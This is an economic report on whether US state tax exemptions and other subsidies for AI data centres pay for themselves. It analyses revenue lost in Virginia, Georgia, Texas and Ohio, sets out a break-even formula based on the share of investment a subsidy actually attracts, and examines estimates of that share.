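# Do public subsidies for AI companies pay for themselves? The economic evidence on tax revenue and jobs

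## What governments give AI companies, and what "paying for itself" means

Public subsidies for AI companies are tax exemptions, tax credits, grants, loans and other advantages that governments give to firms that develop artificial intelligence or supply the computing power it needs. In the United States, most of this support goes to data centres, which house the computers that companies use to train and run AI models. State and local governments compete for these sites, and officials often defend the cost by arguing that the money will come back as tax revenue and jobs.

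Economists studied business subsidies long before AI companies received them. Their estimates of the return vary widely, partly because their methods differ and partly because "return" can mean several things.

### Forms of support

The most common form of subsidy is the sales-tax exemption, which frees a company from state and usually local tax on what it buys. *Cloudy With a Loss of Spending Control* (LeRoy and Tarczynska, 2025) lists what a data centre can typically buy tax-free: construction materials, servers, server racks, cabling, backup generators, batteries, cooling systems and security equipment. Its publisher, Good Jobs First, is a Washington research group that campaigns for states to cancel such subsidies.

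Cities, counties and other local bodies can add a property-tax abatement, which reduces the local tax on land, buildings or equipment for a set number of years. Cobler and Keemahill (2026) report that Texas local governments are giving up more than $1 billion in abatements to data centers.

Income-tax credits are subtracted directly from a tax bill. Illinois offers one worth 20% of the wages paid to the construction workers who build a data centre, according to Hong's *Big tech is investing millions in data centers* (2026). Mississippi exempts data-centre profits from income tax altogether. Some states also arrange special electricity rates, which the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *States Began Scaling Back Expensive Subsidies for Data Centers* (2026) counts as subsidies.

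National governments mostly use other tools. They let companies deduct the cost of equipment and research from taxable profit, sometimes in the year of purchase instead of over the life of the asset. They also give grants, which companies keep, and loans, which are subsidies because the terms are easier than a bank would offer. Under a loan guarantee, the government pays only if the borrower defaults, so the cost may not be visible for years.

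### Why the sales-tax exemption costs the most

A hyperscale data centre is a large site that a cloud or AI company builds to run its own computing, so that company makes nearly all the purchases and keeps nearly all the tax saving. The owner of a colocation data centre supplies the building, power and cooling and leases space to other companies, which usually bring their own servers. Much of the tax saving can go to these tenants if state law covers their equipment too.

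Both kinds need a lot of capital and few workers, because the servers do the work that customers pay for. Staff monitor the servers, replace failed parts, maintain the power and cooling, and guard the building. Hong reports that Virginia requires at least $150 million in investment and 50 new jobs to qualify, or $3 million per job. In Texas, Cobler and Keemahill found that 53 local tax agreements across 34 data centres guaranteed 465 jobs, or about 14 per site. Actual staffing may well be higher, because roughly half of the agreements set no job requirement. Construction employs many more people, but only until the building is finished.

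A tax on purchases is therefore a large and recurring expense for this business. The structure and electrical systems can last more than 20 years, but Hong reports that equipment under the strain of AI computing can last as little as three, and LeRoy and Tarczynska say servers are replaced every two to five years. Hong cites an estimate by the Tax Foundation, a tax-policy research group, that a $5 billion data centre could easily spend over $1 billion a year on machinery and equipment. At Ohio's state sales-tax rate of 5.75%, exempting $1 billion of annual purchases saves a single site $57.5 million a year.

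Meta's Hyperion project in Louisiana shows how much AI chips can add to the value of a tax exemption. The site will be exempt from state and local sales tax on its equipment for 20 years. Fortune (2026) cites an estimate by Sherwood News that the graphics processors alone, the chips used for AI, will cost roughly $35 billion. At Louisiana's combined rate of 9.56%, the exemption on that purchase would save Meta about $3.3 billion. If the chips lasted five years, the site would use four sets of them during the exemption.

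Ohio's figures allow a rough check on how directly the cost of the exemption follows from spending. Data centres with exemptions there reported $27.2 billion of capital investment in 2025, according to the governor's statement in Peak of Ohio's *Governor DeWine announces pause of data center tax exemption*. At the state's 5.75% sales tax rate, the tax on that amount would be just under $1.6 billion. Signal Cleveland reported that the exemption cost the state $1.6 billion that year. The two figures are closer than one should expect, since capital investment can include land and labour that sales tax would not reach.

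Washington State's legislature removed replacement servers from its data centre tax exemption from July 2026, a change that Venable's *Data Center Tax Incentives Under Pressure as States Reassess Costs* (2026) contrasts with outright repeal. The governor's office expected the change to raise $60 million a year. The governor has since proposed ending the state's last exemption for new data centres, which would raise a little over $25 million, according to Robinson's *Data Centers To Lose Out on Tax Breaks in $25 Million Boost*. The second figure leaves out existing sites, so the two are not strictly comparable, but they fit the view that much of the money goes to replacement equipment.

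### The scale in 2025 and 2026

The National Conference of State Legislatures (2026) counted 37 states with dedicated data-centre incentives in February 2026, all of which included a sales-tax exemption. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, which favours repeal, uses a wider definition and counts 40 states with some form of subsidy.

As of April 2025, the ten costliest programmes that Good Jobs First could identify waived about $3.1 billion a year in total, according to Bloomberg Government's *State Losses From Data Center Tax Breaks Top $3 Billion Annually* (2025). Less than a year later, The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Georgia’s sales tax breaks for data centers tally more than $2.5 billion* (2026) reported that Georgia alone was projecting $2.5 billion in losses. Virginia's exemptions reached $1.6 billion in 2025, according to the Uptime Institute (2026). Texas gave up between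 $5 million and $30 million a year from 2014 to 2022, more than $150 million in 2023, and at least $1.3 billion in 2026, according to Cobler and Mahajan's *Texas losing a billion dollars a year on data center tax break* (2026).

State forecasters missed most of this growth, even over short periods.

| State and year | Earlier forecast | Later figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Georgia, fiscal 2026 | $327 million | $2.5 billion | The Atlanta Journal-Constitution |
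| Texas, fiscal 2025 | $130 million | $1.0 billion | LeRoy and Tarczynska |
| Ohio, 2025 | $136 million | $1.6 billion | Signal Cleveland |

The design of the exemptions explains part of the error. Legislatures wrote most of the eligibility rules when data centres were far smaller, so almost any new site now qualifies. As of April 2025, LeRoy and Tarczynska found no state that capped what a single company could save or what the whole programme could cost in a year. Unlike a grant programme with a fixed budget, an uncapped exemption costs the state more as companies buy more.

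Comparisons between states need some care. The Georgia total combines state and local tax and covers two exemptions, one of which is open to companies in several industries that buy more than $15 million of computer equipment (Griffin and Dunn, 2026, *Fiscal Note for Senate Bill 408*). The other, written specifically for data centres, cost the state treasury $474.2 million in 2025. The Texas exemption does not cover local sales tax. Methods can matter as much as coverage. Virginia first estimated its cost for fiscal 2022 at $81 million, then a year later, using a new method, at $411 million.

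LeRoy and Tarczynska found in April 2025 that 12 of the 32 states with incentives published no figure for the revenue they lost. A year later their group, Good Jobs First, counted 14, according to States Newsroom's *Many states don’t report losses from data center tax breaks, study says* (2026). In some of these states, no agency collects the data. In others, privacy law forbids publication when only a handful of companies claim the exemption, because a total would reveal what each had saved. Indiana gave that reason in 2024. It has since disclosed a loss of $655 million up to 2025, with Amazon receiving more than 83% of the 2025 benefit, according to a Good Jobs First release that AutoInformed reprinted. Good Jobs First also argues that states must disclose these sums under an existing accounting standard, which requires governments to report revenue lost to tax abatements. The group has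 an interest in large numbers, but most of those it publishes come from the states' own budget documents.

The rising cost has led some states to cut back their data-centre subsidies. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities counted at least 25 states where legislators introduced bills to restrict or repeal the subsidies in 2026. Eight states passed one, but only Maine repealed its subsidies entirely. The governors of Illinois, Massachusetts and Ohio paused their states' programmes.

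All these totals measure forgone revenue, which is the tax a company would have owed on its actual purchases without the exemption. Some tax specialists object to treating this as a subsidy. The National Taxpayers Union's *Sound Policies Not Subsidies Data Center Equipment Tax Exemptions* (2026) argues that states almost always exempt business equipment from sales tax, and that data centres receive the same treatment as other businesses. The economic idea behind this is sound. A sales tax is meant to fall on final consumers, and a tax on business equipment raises the prices those consumers pay, which may then be taxed again. This argument is relevant to whether an exemption is good tax policy, but it does not change the budget arithmetic, because a state that ended the exemption would collect the tax from every data centre that stayed.

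### Three meanings of "pays for itself"

When an official says that an exemption pays for itself, the claim may be about the treasury, the public as a whole or the nation. Evidence for one of these claims may not support the others.

The claim about the treasury is the narrowest. In this sense, a subsidy pays for itself if its fiscal return, economists' term for the additional tax revenue per dollar of subsidy, is at least one dollar. The result can differ between state and local governments. Christopher Kimm, an executive at the data-centre operator Equinix, told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that an exemption is "effectively a tax sourcing question", because the state gives up sales tax while local governments gain property tax. A county can therefore gain revenue from a project that costs the state money, although the newspaper notes that local governments often grant abatements of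 their own, which reduce that gain.

The claim about the public is that residents gain more than the government spends. This is usually measured by the economic return, the additional output or income per dollar of subsidy. Most of that income goes to workers, landowners and shareholders, and only a fraction reaches the treasury as tax, so the fiscal return can be much lower. The Georgia Department of Audits and Accounts' *Tax Incentive Evaluation* (2025) puts the economic return on Georgia's exemption at 289% and the fiscal return at 4%. A state may reasonably accept a fiscal loss for a wider benefit, as it does with schools and roads. But a high economic return is weaker evidence of benefit than it looks, because it measures output or income rather than how much better off residents are. If an electrician leaves a building site for a better-paid job at a data centre, the whole new wage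 counts towards the data centre's economic impact, but the electrician gains only the difference between the two wages.

The national claim is harder still to establish. Fortune (2026) reported that when Ohio paused its exemption, business groups and labour unions warned that the state could lose investment to other states. That is a serious argument for Ohio but a very weak one for the United States, because a data centre that moves from Ohio to Indiana leaves the country with the same number of data centres and, if Indiana had to offer an exemption to win it, less tax revenue. The country gains only if a subsidy attracts a project that companies would otherwise have built abroad or not at all, or moves one to a place where it does more good.

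### Total and additional effects

All three claims depend on the difference between what subsidised companies do and what they do because of the subsidy. Suppose a state exempts ten data centres from sales tax. Each employs 100 people, pays $20 million a year in other taxes and saves $30 million a year through the exemption. Seven would have come anyway, and three came because of the exemption.

The state can truthfully announce that its data centres employ 1,000 people and pay $200 million in tax. Those are total effects. The additional effects, which exist only because of the subsidy, are 300 jobs and $60 million. The official cost is $300 million in forgone tax, but the last three data centres would not have been there without the exemption, so the state loses only the $210 million that the other seven would have paid. After subtracting the $60 million gain, it is $150 million worse off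 each year.

Public debate focuses largely on totals. Ohio's governor, Mike DeWine, defended the state's programme by pointing to roughly $37 billion of data-centre investment over 2024 and 2025. Cobler (2026), in *Study*, reported a projection that data centres will generate $5.1 billion a year for Texas by 2028, after the tax breaks. Determining whether the exemptions pay for themselves also requires an estimate of the but-for share, the proportion of the investment that would not have happened in that place without the subsidy.

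Georgia's budget officials made this correction for a bill that would close the state's data-centre exemption to new purchases five years early, at the start of 2027. Griffin and Dunn estimated that the state would gain $858.6 million in fiscal 2030 if companies went on buying as planned. They then applied a but-for share of 30%, taken from a University of Georgia evaluation, which reduced the gain to $601.0 million. The $257.6 million difference is tax on equipment that, on this assumption, companies would not buy in Georgia without the exemption.

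## The arithmetic of breaking even

The reasoning that Georgia's budget officials used to correct a single estimate also gives a general rule for how high the but-for share must be before an exemption pays for itself. That threshold depends only on how much tax governments collect from the subsidised projects and how much they exempt.

### The break-even share

Let R be the tax that governments still collect from the subsidised projects, such as property tax on the buildings and income tax on the wages. Let E be the tax they waive, and let b be the but-for share of the investment, as a fraction.

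With the exemption in force, all the projects come and governments collect R. Without it, only the fraction 1 − b would come. Those projects would pay their part of the ordinary taxes, which is (1 − b)R, and they would also pay the tax that the exemption now spares them, which is (1 − b)E. The programme's effect on revenue is the difference between the two cases:

R − (1 − b)(R + E) = bR − (1 − b)E

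On the right-hand side, bR is the revenue from projects that the exemption attracted, and (1 − b)E is the tax that governments gave up on projects that would have come anyway.

The programme breaks even when bR equals (1 − b)E. Solving for b gives:

b = E / (R + E)

In the earlier example of ten data centres, R was $200 million a year and E was $300 million, so the break-even share was 300/500, or 60%. Six of the ten would have to be there because of the exemption, and only three were.

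Whether an exemption pays for itself depends on the but-for share as well as on R and E. If R equals E, the programme needs a but-for share of 50% to break even, and even if R is twice E it needs 33%. Officials often compare only R and E, and wrongly conclude that an exemption pays for itself if the subsidised companies pay more tax than they save. A programme that collects far less than it exempts can still make money if nearly all the projects came because of it.

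The formula treats the projects that a subsidy attracts as typical of all subsidized projects. A state with records for each site could drop that assumption, but it would still have to judge which sites came because of the subsidy.

### Virginia's figures

The Virginia Department of Taxation's *Biennial Data Center Retail Sales and Use Tax Exemption Report* (2026), which state law requires every two years, covers fiscal 2024 and 2025. Data-centre operators reported investing $80.6 billion in those two years, including $54.8 billion on exempt equipment and software. The exemption saved them $3.23 billion in state and local tax.

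The Virginia Economic Development Partnership, the state agency that recruits companies, built a model to estimate tax revenue from the reported jobs and investment. It estimated that the projects would generate $5.35 billion in state and local tax over five years.

With R at $5.35 billion and E at $3.23 billion, the break-even share is about 38%. This figure and the results in the table are this report's calculations from the department's totals. The department uses the 90% share, which it takes from the state's legislative auditor. The 30% share is Georgia's, and 10% is a low case for comparison.

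| But-for share | State and local together | State alone | Localities alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | +$4.5 billion | +$1.3 billion | +$3.2 billion |
| 30% | −$0.7 billion | −$1.4 billion | +$0.7 billion |
| 10% | −$2.4 billion | −$2.2 billion | −$0.1 billion |
| Break-even share | 38% | 61% | 13% |

The state and its localities have very different break-even shares because the state bears most of the cost but receives only about a third of the modelled revenue. Virginia Business reports that about $1.6 billion of the $1.9 billion exempted in fiscal 2025 was state revenue, or roughly 83%. The state receives $1.72 billion of the modelled revenue, and localities receive the other $3.63 billion, mostly as property tax. At a but-for share of 30%, localities would come out ahead, while the state would give up about twice as much revenue as it gained. The split between state and local tax is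 approximate, but the state's result does not depend much on it. If the state bore only three-quarters of the cost, its break-even share would still be 59%.

The break-even share has risen slightly. In the previous edition, the Virginia Department of Taxation (2024) put five-year revenue at $3.00 billion and the exemption at $1.58 billion for fiscal 2022 and 2023, which gives a break-even share of 34%. Over the next two years, the exemption doubled while modelled revenue grew by 78%. Part of that difference may come from the model, because the agency changed how it estimates the number of jobs each data centre supports elsewhere in the economy.

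### Why the department reports a smaller gain

At a but-for share of 90%, the formula gives a gain of $4.5 billion. The Virginia Department of Taxation uses the same share and totals but arrives at $1.25 billion.

In both calculations, a tenth of the projects would still come without the exemption, and they would pay $858 million in all, counting both their ordinary taxes and the tax they now avoid. The calculations differ on what happens with the exemption. The department subtracts the entire $3.23 billion exemption from the $5.35 billion of modelled revenue and compares the remaining $2.11 billion with the $858 million.

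But the $5.35 billion never included the exempted tax, so the department had no reason to subtract it. Doing so counts sales tax on every project as a cost of the programme, including the nine-tenths of projects that the department assumes would not otherwise have come to Virginia. The gap between the two answers is exactly E. The department partly acknowledges the problem in its list of limitations, where it says that the programme's effective cost would exclude revenue forgone on data centres that would not otherwise have come.

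Treating an exemption as a cash payment can still give the right answer. If Virginia collected sales tax on all the equipment and then refunded it, the refund would cost $3.23 billion, but the tax collected on the projects it attracted would count as additional revenue. The department's calculation includes the refund but omits that revenue.

This error makes the exemption look worse than the Virginia Department of Taxation's own assumptions imply. Under the department's method, the programme would need a but-for share of 75% to break even. The 2024 edition made a different error, assuming that the remaining tenth of projects would keep their exemption even in the scenario with no exemption. The gain is then b(R − E). If R is larger than E, this is positive at any but-for share above zero, so the method cannot show a loss for Virginia however few projects the exemption attracts. By coincidence,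 the two editions report almost the same gain, $1.28 billion and $1.25 billion.

Published fiscal returns can have the same problem. *Virginia data center tax break returns 22 cents per $1* (Potomac Local News, 2026) reports that Virginia's legislative auditor puts the state's return at 22 cents per dollar of total exempted tax. A return below one dollar on that basis does not prove that the treasury lost money, because the state might not have collected some of that tax even without the exemption.

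Virginia's 2026 budget debate shows how much depends on b. The state Senate proposed ending the exemption in 2027. The Commonwealth Institute's *Virginia data center tax exemption* reports an estimate that this would raise more than $1.9 billion in state and local revenue over two years. WHRO (2026) reported that the industry replied by citing the estimate that 90% of the investment would not have occurred in Virginia without the exemption. The two estimates are incompatible, because two years of exemptions are worth about $3.9 billion at the 2025 level. If 90% of the exempted spending disappeared, governments would collect only about $390 million from the rest and would also lose other taxes.

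The truth for the first few years may lie in between, because a company that has already paid for a building has a strong reason to keep filling it with servers, even at the full tax rate. The but-for share could therefore be much lower for replacement equipment than for new sites, at least until the building needs major work.

### How far to trust the inputs

Both of Virginia's inputs to the formula have weaknesses. Operators reported their own investment, jobs and tax savings, and neither the department nor the development agency independently checked the figures.

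The revenue estimate also includes tax from workers who already had their jobs. The agency counts these jobs as "saved" because it assumes that a data centre might become obsolete and close without the replacement equipment that the exemption encourages. That may be true of some sites, but the agency applies the assumption to all of them, and so credits the programme with 7,785 existing jobs in fiscal 2025, almost five times the number of new ones. The agency also makes a separate five-year projection for each year's investment and adds the two projections together. Since the periods overlap, the total may count some of the same workers' taxes twice.

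Other choices lower the estimate. The five-year window matches the usual life of the equipment, but the building produces property tax for much longer. A longer window would increase R, although it would also increase E each time the company replaced its servers. The model also leaves out some smaller sources of revenue, including the tax on electricity consumption.

The table omits local incentives because companies do not have to report them. Any abatement a county granted would reduce the tax it collects, so the local column is probably too favourable.

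It is not known how far these errors offset each other, but the break-even share is not very sensitive to them. If actual revenue were a quarter lower than the model's estimate, the share would rise from 38% to 45%, a small change compared with the gap between but-for shares of 30% and 90%.

### The cost of each additional job

The same reports show how much tax Virginia and its localities exempt for each new job. The table uses the operators' figures for net new direct jobs, meaning jobs at the data centres themselves. The last column is this report's own calculation.

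| Fiscal year | Tax exempted | Net new direct jobs | Exemption per new job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $673 million | 1,350 | $0.5 million |
| 2023 | $903 million | 792 | $1.1 million |
| 2024 | $1,292 million | 1,197 | $1.1 million |
| 2025 | $1,941 million | 1,610 | $1.2 million |

These figures assume that every new job exists because of the exemption. Dividing them by b, the but-for share, gives the cost per additional job. The $1.2 million for 2025 becomes $1.3 million if b is 90%, $4.0 million if it is 30% and $12 million if it is 10%.

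Washington State's auditors found that the state's tax exemption for urban data centres cost $42.4 million between 2023 and 2026 and created 53 permanent jobs, according to Focal News' *Washington Data Center Tax Break Delivered 53 Jobs for $42 Million* (2026). That is $800,000 per job.

A year's exemption covers replacement equipment at old sites as well as new equipment at new ones, so some of the money supports existing jobs. Dividing the 2025 exemption by all 9,395 direct jobs gives about $207,000 per job for that year, still well above the average salary of nearly $120,000 that operators reported for their new positions.

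A wider count of jobs lowers the exemption per job much further. The Virginia Department of Taxation estimates that data centres supported another 22,107 jobs elsewhere in the economy in 2025, which brings the figure down to about $62,000. In a separate review, the legislative auditor found that each $1 million of exempted tax generated 29 jobs (Scott, 2026, *Data center sales tax break cost state $4 billion over 5 years*). That is about $34,000 per job, roughly one thirty-fifth of the figure for new direct jobs.

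Much of the difference comes from construction. The auditor's *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024) found that most of the industry's economic benefits came from building the sites, and relatively little from running them. An official who quotes the low cost per job and a critic who quotes the high one are therefore counting different jobs.

Using E as the whole cost when calculating cost per job also repeats the department's mistake. Using the net loss from the break-even formula avoids it. If the but-for share is 30%, Virginia and its localities lose about $660 million on the two years' investment and gain roughly 840 direct jobs, or about $780,000 per job. If the share is 90%, there is no net loss, so the cost per job is zero.

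### Costs outside the formula

The break-even formula compares two amounts of tax. It leaves out several costs that result from growth and from funding the subsidy.

New jobs bring new residents, who need schools, roads and other services. Pew Charitable Trusts' *New research highlights ways to increase impact and limit costs* (2018) lists this among the effects people sometimes overlook, and says the added tax revenue will generally not cover an incentive's cost. Data centres have small permanent staffs, so they should create less of this added demand for services than a factory of similar value. For example, if services took up a fifth of the modelled revenue in Virginia, the break-even share would rise from 38% to 43%.

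A subsidised project can also displace other businesses. The Upjohn Institute's *Business incentives introduction* explains that growth raises housing prices and other local costs, which drives some firms away. A data centre may take up land or grid capacity that another taxpayer would have wanted. Any tax those firms would have paid is a cost of the subsidy, but it is hard to measure because nobody records businesses that never opened.

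The break-even share also depends on timing, because a company saves the sales tax when it buys the equipment, while governments collect most of the other revenue later. Economists account for this delay by discounting, which means valuing future money less than money today. If Virginia's revenue arrived in five equal payments, one at the end of each year, the break-even share would be 41% at a 5% discount rate. The correction is modest because the period is short. It would matter more for a project whose property-tax revenue began only after a long abatement.

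The largest omission may be how governments pay for a programme that loses money. States must cut spending or raise other taxes, and either can reduce local incomes. The economist Timothy Bartik simulated these choices in *Who Benefits From Economic Development Incentives?* (2018). He found that paying for incentives by cutting school spending has very negative effects on local incomes, and that the poorest residents bear a disproportionate share of the loss. In the simulation, the benefits of a typical incentive package turn negative after as little as 22 years, according to a summary by the Upjohn Institute, where Bartik works. The delay is plausible because children who received a worse education would earn less only as adults.

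These financing costs apply to the net loss, (1 − b)E − bR, rather than the whole exemption. A programme above its break-even share leaves no loss to finance once the later revenue has arrived, while one far below it leaves nearly the whole exemption to finance. An evaluation of Georgia's exemption for computer equipment, which data centres can also use, projected $144.6 million in forgone tax for 2026 and less than $3 million in tax from new activity. *Computer equipment tax break yields little return for Georgia* (Tagami, 2026) reports that the evaluators concluded the state could use the money more productively.

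### The marginal value of public funds

A subsidy that loses money for the treasury may still be worth its cost, because the tax that governments give up is money that someone else keeps. The marginal value of public funds compares the two. It is the benefit of a policy to its recipients divided by the policy's net cost to the government:

marginal value of public funds = recipients' willingness to pay / net cost to the government

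Willingness to pay is the most that recipients would give up to have the policy. Net cost is the initial spending adjusted for every later effect on the budget. If a government gives someone a dollar in cash and the person's behaviour does not change, the recipient's willingness to pay and the government's net cost are both one dollar, so the ratio of the two is 1. If the person works less because of the money, tax revenue falls and the ratio drops below 1. If the person uses the money to get more education and then earns more, the government recovers part of the cost in tax and the ratio rises.

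In *A Unified Welfare Analysis of Government Policies*, Hendren and Sprung-Keyser (2020) calculated this ratio for 133 US policy changes. Most policies aimed at adults had values between 0.5 and 2. Direct investments in the health and education of low-income children averaged more than 5, and many of them paid for themselves. For example, four large expansions of children's health insurance returned an average of $1.78 to the government for each dollar it first spent.

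The net cost of a tax exemption is the break-even formula with its sign reversed, (1 − b)E − bR. The companies that would have come anyway value the exemption at its full amount, (1 − b)E, because it leaves them with that much more money. Those that came because of it value it at less than they save, because some of the saving makes up for what they preferred about another location. Leaving out this second group underestimates what companies gain.

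Applied to Virginia's figures for state and local budgets combined, this estimate gives a marginal value of 1.2 at a but-for share of 10%, 3.4 at 30% and 9.1 at 35%. These are also original calculations. The ratio rises steeply because the net cost shrinks much faster than the companies' benefit. At the break-even share of 38%, the net cost is zero and the ratio has no finite value.

Above that share, the government ends up with more money than it started with, so the net cost is negative. Dividing the benefit by a negative cost would give a negative ratio, which would rank a policy that pays for itself below one that wastes money. Hendren and Sprung-Keyser therefore define the marginal value as infinite whenever recipients benefit and the net cost is negative. An infinite value means that recipients gain at no net cost to taxpayers, however small the gain.

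Traditional benefit-cost analysis instead adds the recovered tax to the benefits. A one-dollar tax cut that fully pays for itself then has a benefit of two dollars, one for the taxpayer and one for the treasury, and a finite ratio of 2. Hendren and Sprung-Keyser (2022), in *The Case for Using the MVPF in Empirical Welfare Analysis*, defend the MVPF against this method. Economists have not settled which measure governments should use, and *Optimal Policy Reforms* cites an exchange on the question between these two authors and the economists García and Heckman.

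Even if the exemption has a high marginal value, whether Virginia should have it depends on who benefits. At a but-for share of 30%, the marginal value of 3.4 means that Virginia's governments can deliver $3.40 to data-centre companies for each dollar of net cost. Hendren and Sprung-Keyser stress that choosing between two policies depends on how much one cares about the people each policy benefits. Most shareholders of a large cloud company live outside Virginia, so a state that counted only its own residents would leave out most of the companies' gain and count local benefits instead, such as higher wages.

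Wages overstate what workers gain from the jobs, so the value of the jobs has to be estimated separately. *Firms and Policy Incidence* (Paradisi, 2021) extends the formula to include what workers lose when a job disappears, using estimates of how policies affect employment at individual firms.

The claim that nobody loses also assumes that everyone the policy affects values it positively, as Hendren and Sprung-Keyser state in a footnote. A resident who would pay to be rid of a data centre's noise does not value it positively. Virginia's figures also leave out the tax that another state loses when a project moves to Virginia, so a policy with an infinite marginal value for Virginia could have a low one for the country.

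The infinite result is fragile even for Virginia's own budgets. Hendren and Sprung-Keyser found an infinite value for the 1981 cut in the top federal income-tax rate from 70% to 50%, but their estimate was too statistically uncertain to rule out a value of 1. Virginia's exemption has a similar problem near the break-even point, where raising the but-for share from 30% to 40% moves the marginal value from 3.4 to infinity. Few estimates of how companies choose their locations are precise enough to distinguish 30% from 40%.

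## How often a subsidy changes a company's decision

Researchers have to estimate the but-for share because a company chooses each site only once, either with the subsidy or without it, so nobody can observe what it would otherwise have done. Published estimates for data centres range from 30% to 90%. Virginia's state and local governments together need a share of about 38% to break even on their exemption.

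Some participants in the debate assume the but-for share rather than estimate it. In slides for an Idaho legislative meeting, the internet industry group NetChoice (2019) quoted the fiscal note for a proposed tax exemption. According to the note, data centres would very likely go to other states without the exemption, so Idaho would lose no tax by granting it. That amounts to a but-for share of 100%. Critics who count all forgone revenue as a loss assume a share of zero. The Georgia Department of Audits and Accounts made this point about the totals that Good Jobs First publishes.

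### Ways of estimating the share

The simplest way to estimate how often subsidies change decisions is to ask companies. They know their own decisions best, but they have a reason to say a subsidy mattered, since their answers may affect whether it continues. The results also depend on the wording of the question. Asking whether the subsidy mattered can make the share of decisions changed by subsidies look too high, while asking companies to rank factors can make it look too low. Even if few executives rank tax breaks first, a tax break can still decide the choice between two otherwise similar sites.

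In a second method, economists estimate how much investment or employment changes when taxes or other costs change, then apply that response to the size of the subsidy. They don't have to rely on what companies say about themselves, but they must assume that a response estimated from small cost differences also holds for large ones, and that an estimate for business in general fits the subsidized industry. Errors in these assumptions can make the result too high or too low.

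Researchers can also compare subsidised companies with similar unsubsidised ones. The main difficulty is that companies tend to apply when they already plan to expand, and officials prefer applicants that look likely to succeed. Subsidised companies would therefore often have grown faster anyway, so a simple comparison overstates the subsidy's effect. Matching companies by size, industry and past growth helps, but only with differences that appear in the data. A natural experiment is more convincing. For example, if a programme scores its applicants, researchers can compare those just above the cut-off for an award with those just below it, because the two groups should be very similar.

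Comparisons between states can also overstate a subsidy's effect. If Georgia's exemption draws a data centre away from Alabama, Georgia gains one and Alabama loses one, so Georgia's total rises by two relative to Alabama's. A researcher who used Alabama to estimate what would have happened in Georgia without the exemption would count twice Georgia's true gain.

### Bartik's review of the research

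Bartik's *'But For' Percentages for Economic Development Incentives* (2018) is the best-known summary of this research. He reviewed 34 estimates from 30 studies of state and local tax breaks and grants to individual firms in the United States. He concluded that typical incentives probably lead between 2% and 25% of recipient firms to choose the place offering the money. At least 75% would have made a similar decision without the incentive.

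Bartik also concluded that many of the studies overestimate the share. This can happen, for example, because growing firms tend to apply for subsidies. He argues that better estimates will require data from comparable areas that change their incentive policies in different ways and by different amounts. Such data would show whether doubling a subsidy doubles its effect, which researchers cannot learn by comparing subsidized firms with unsubsidized ones.

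His range does not apply directly to data centres. It is a share of firms, while the break-even formula uses the share of investment, and a few hyperscale sites can account for much of the tax a state exempts. It also describes incentives of typical size, and a larger subsidy should change more decisions, which is the basis for Virginia's estimate of 90%.

### How Virginia arrived at 90%

The number comes from *Data Center and Manufacturing Incentives* (2019), a report by Virginia's legislative auditor, JLARC, which hired University of Virginia researchers to do the analysis. Using the cost method, they estimated that the exemption had saved data centres about $400 million between fiscal 2010 and 2017, and that this equalled 21% of those data centres' operating costs over 20 years. They then used a scale, which they credit to Bartik, to convert the size of the incentive relative to costs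 into the share of activity it caused. On that scale, 21% corresponded to a but-for share of "up to 90 percent".

The auditor warned that the calculation included only costs, leaving out everything else that affects a company's choice, and that nobody could verify what had motivated the executives. The auditor still used the full 90% to estimate the exemption's effect on jobs and income.

The 21% figure is the weak point, because the measure of operating costs used by Virginia's JLARC must leave out most of what companies spent on buildings and servers. The state's exemption saves companies about six cents per dollar of equipment, so it cannot equal 21% of any total that includes the price of that equipment. If $400 million was 21% of operating costs, those costs were only about $1.9 billion, but JLARC also reported figures that imply about $11.6 billion of data-centre investment by 2017.

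One possible explanation is the auditor's use of value added per employee by industry, which it lists as a data source for its but-for calculations. Value added is what a business produces minus what it buys from other businesses. If the researchers estimated operating costs from an industry average, the estimate was probably too low for data centres, which have unusually large amounts of equipment per worker.

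The data-centre exemption looks much smaller when measured against capital investment. The auditor put its cost at $33 per $1,000 invested, compared with $24 for the average Virginia incentive. That difference is too small to explain a but-for share several times higher than Bartik's range. The comparison somewhat understates the exemption's importance, however, because equipment makes up a larger share of costs for data centres than for most other businesses.

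A rough calculation shows how much the choice of measure matters. Suppose that each saving of 1% of costs wins over the same fraction of the projects that a state has not yet won. For a saving of 21% to produce a but-for share of 90%, that fraction must be about a tenth. The same rule then gives these results for smaller savings:

| Saving as a share of costs | But-for share |
|---|---|
| 1% | 10% |
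| 3.3% | 30% |
| 10% | 67% |
| 21% | 90% |

The auditor's scale may have a different shape, and if it was designed for a narrower measure of cost, 3.3% is the wrong number to enter. But the 90% estimate is reliable only if it is right to leave out most of the equipment, which is the industry's main expense.

*Data Centers in Virginia*, by the same auditor, reported that about 90% of the industry uses the exemption. This figure is easy to confuse with the previous one, but it measures how many companies claim the tax break, including any that would have built in Virginia without it.

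### How Georgia went from 90% to 30%

Georgia's 2022 estimate was also 90%, but it isn't independent evidence because University of Georgia researchers took the figure from Virginia. Privacy rules prevented them from using Georgia's tax records because so few companies had claimed the state's exemption. In their report for the Georgia Department of Audits and Accounts, they said the figure matched industry consultants' comments that a tax break may not "seal the deal" but the lack of one can "kill the deal".

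By 2025 the university had much better data. The state provided information on 34 data centres that were using the exemption or had applied for it, and Aterio, a property-data company, provided a list of data centres across the country. The researchers used a fixed-effects regression, which removes the influence of lasting differences between places, such as climate or distance from the coast, that might otherwise be mistaken for effects of the exemption. They also adjusted for electricity prices, the local supply of labour and wages in data processing. The Georgia Department of Audits and Accounts reported in December 2025 that the exemption accounted for 30% of data-centre activity in Georgia and that the other 70% would probably have occurred without it.

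The researchers think the industry changed as well as the data. Once an area such as Atlanta has trained construction workers and suppliers, growth there speeds up. They also argue that an exemption may become less effective as more states offer one.

This estimate is better grounded than Virginia's because it uses information on where companies actually built, but a fixed-effects model cannot remove influences that change over time. If a state introduces or extends an exemption because developers are already showing interest, the estimated effect may include growth that would have happened anyway. The researchers list the price of electricity among their controls but not the amount of power available, which also changes over time and can determine whether a site is usable.

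The researchers also had no direct count of data-centre jobs in each state, so they estimated employment from floor area, using staffing ratios from applications in Georgia. Those ratios may not fit other states. The researchers considered other ways to isolate the exemption's effect but judged the data too limited. Given these problems, a true share of 15% or 45% would not be surprising, and 45% would be above Virginia's break-even point.

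### What companies look for in a site

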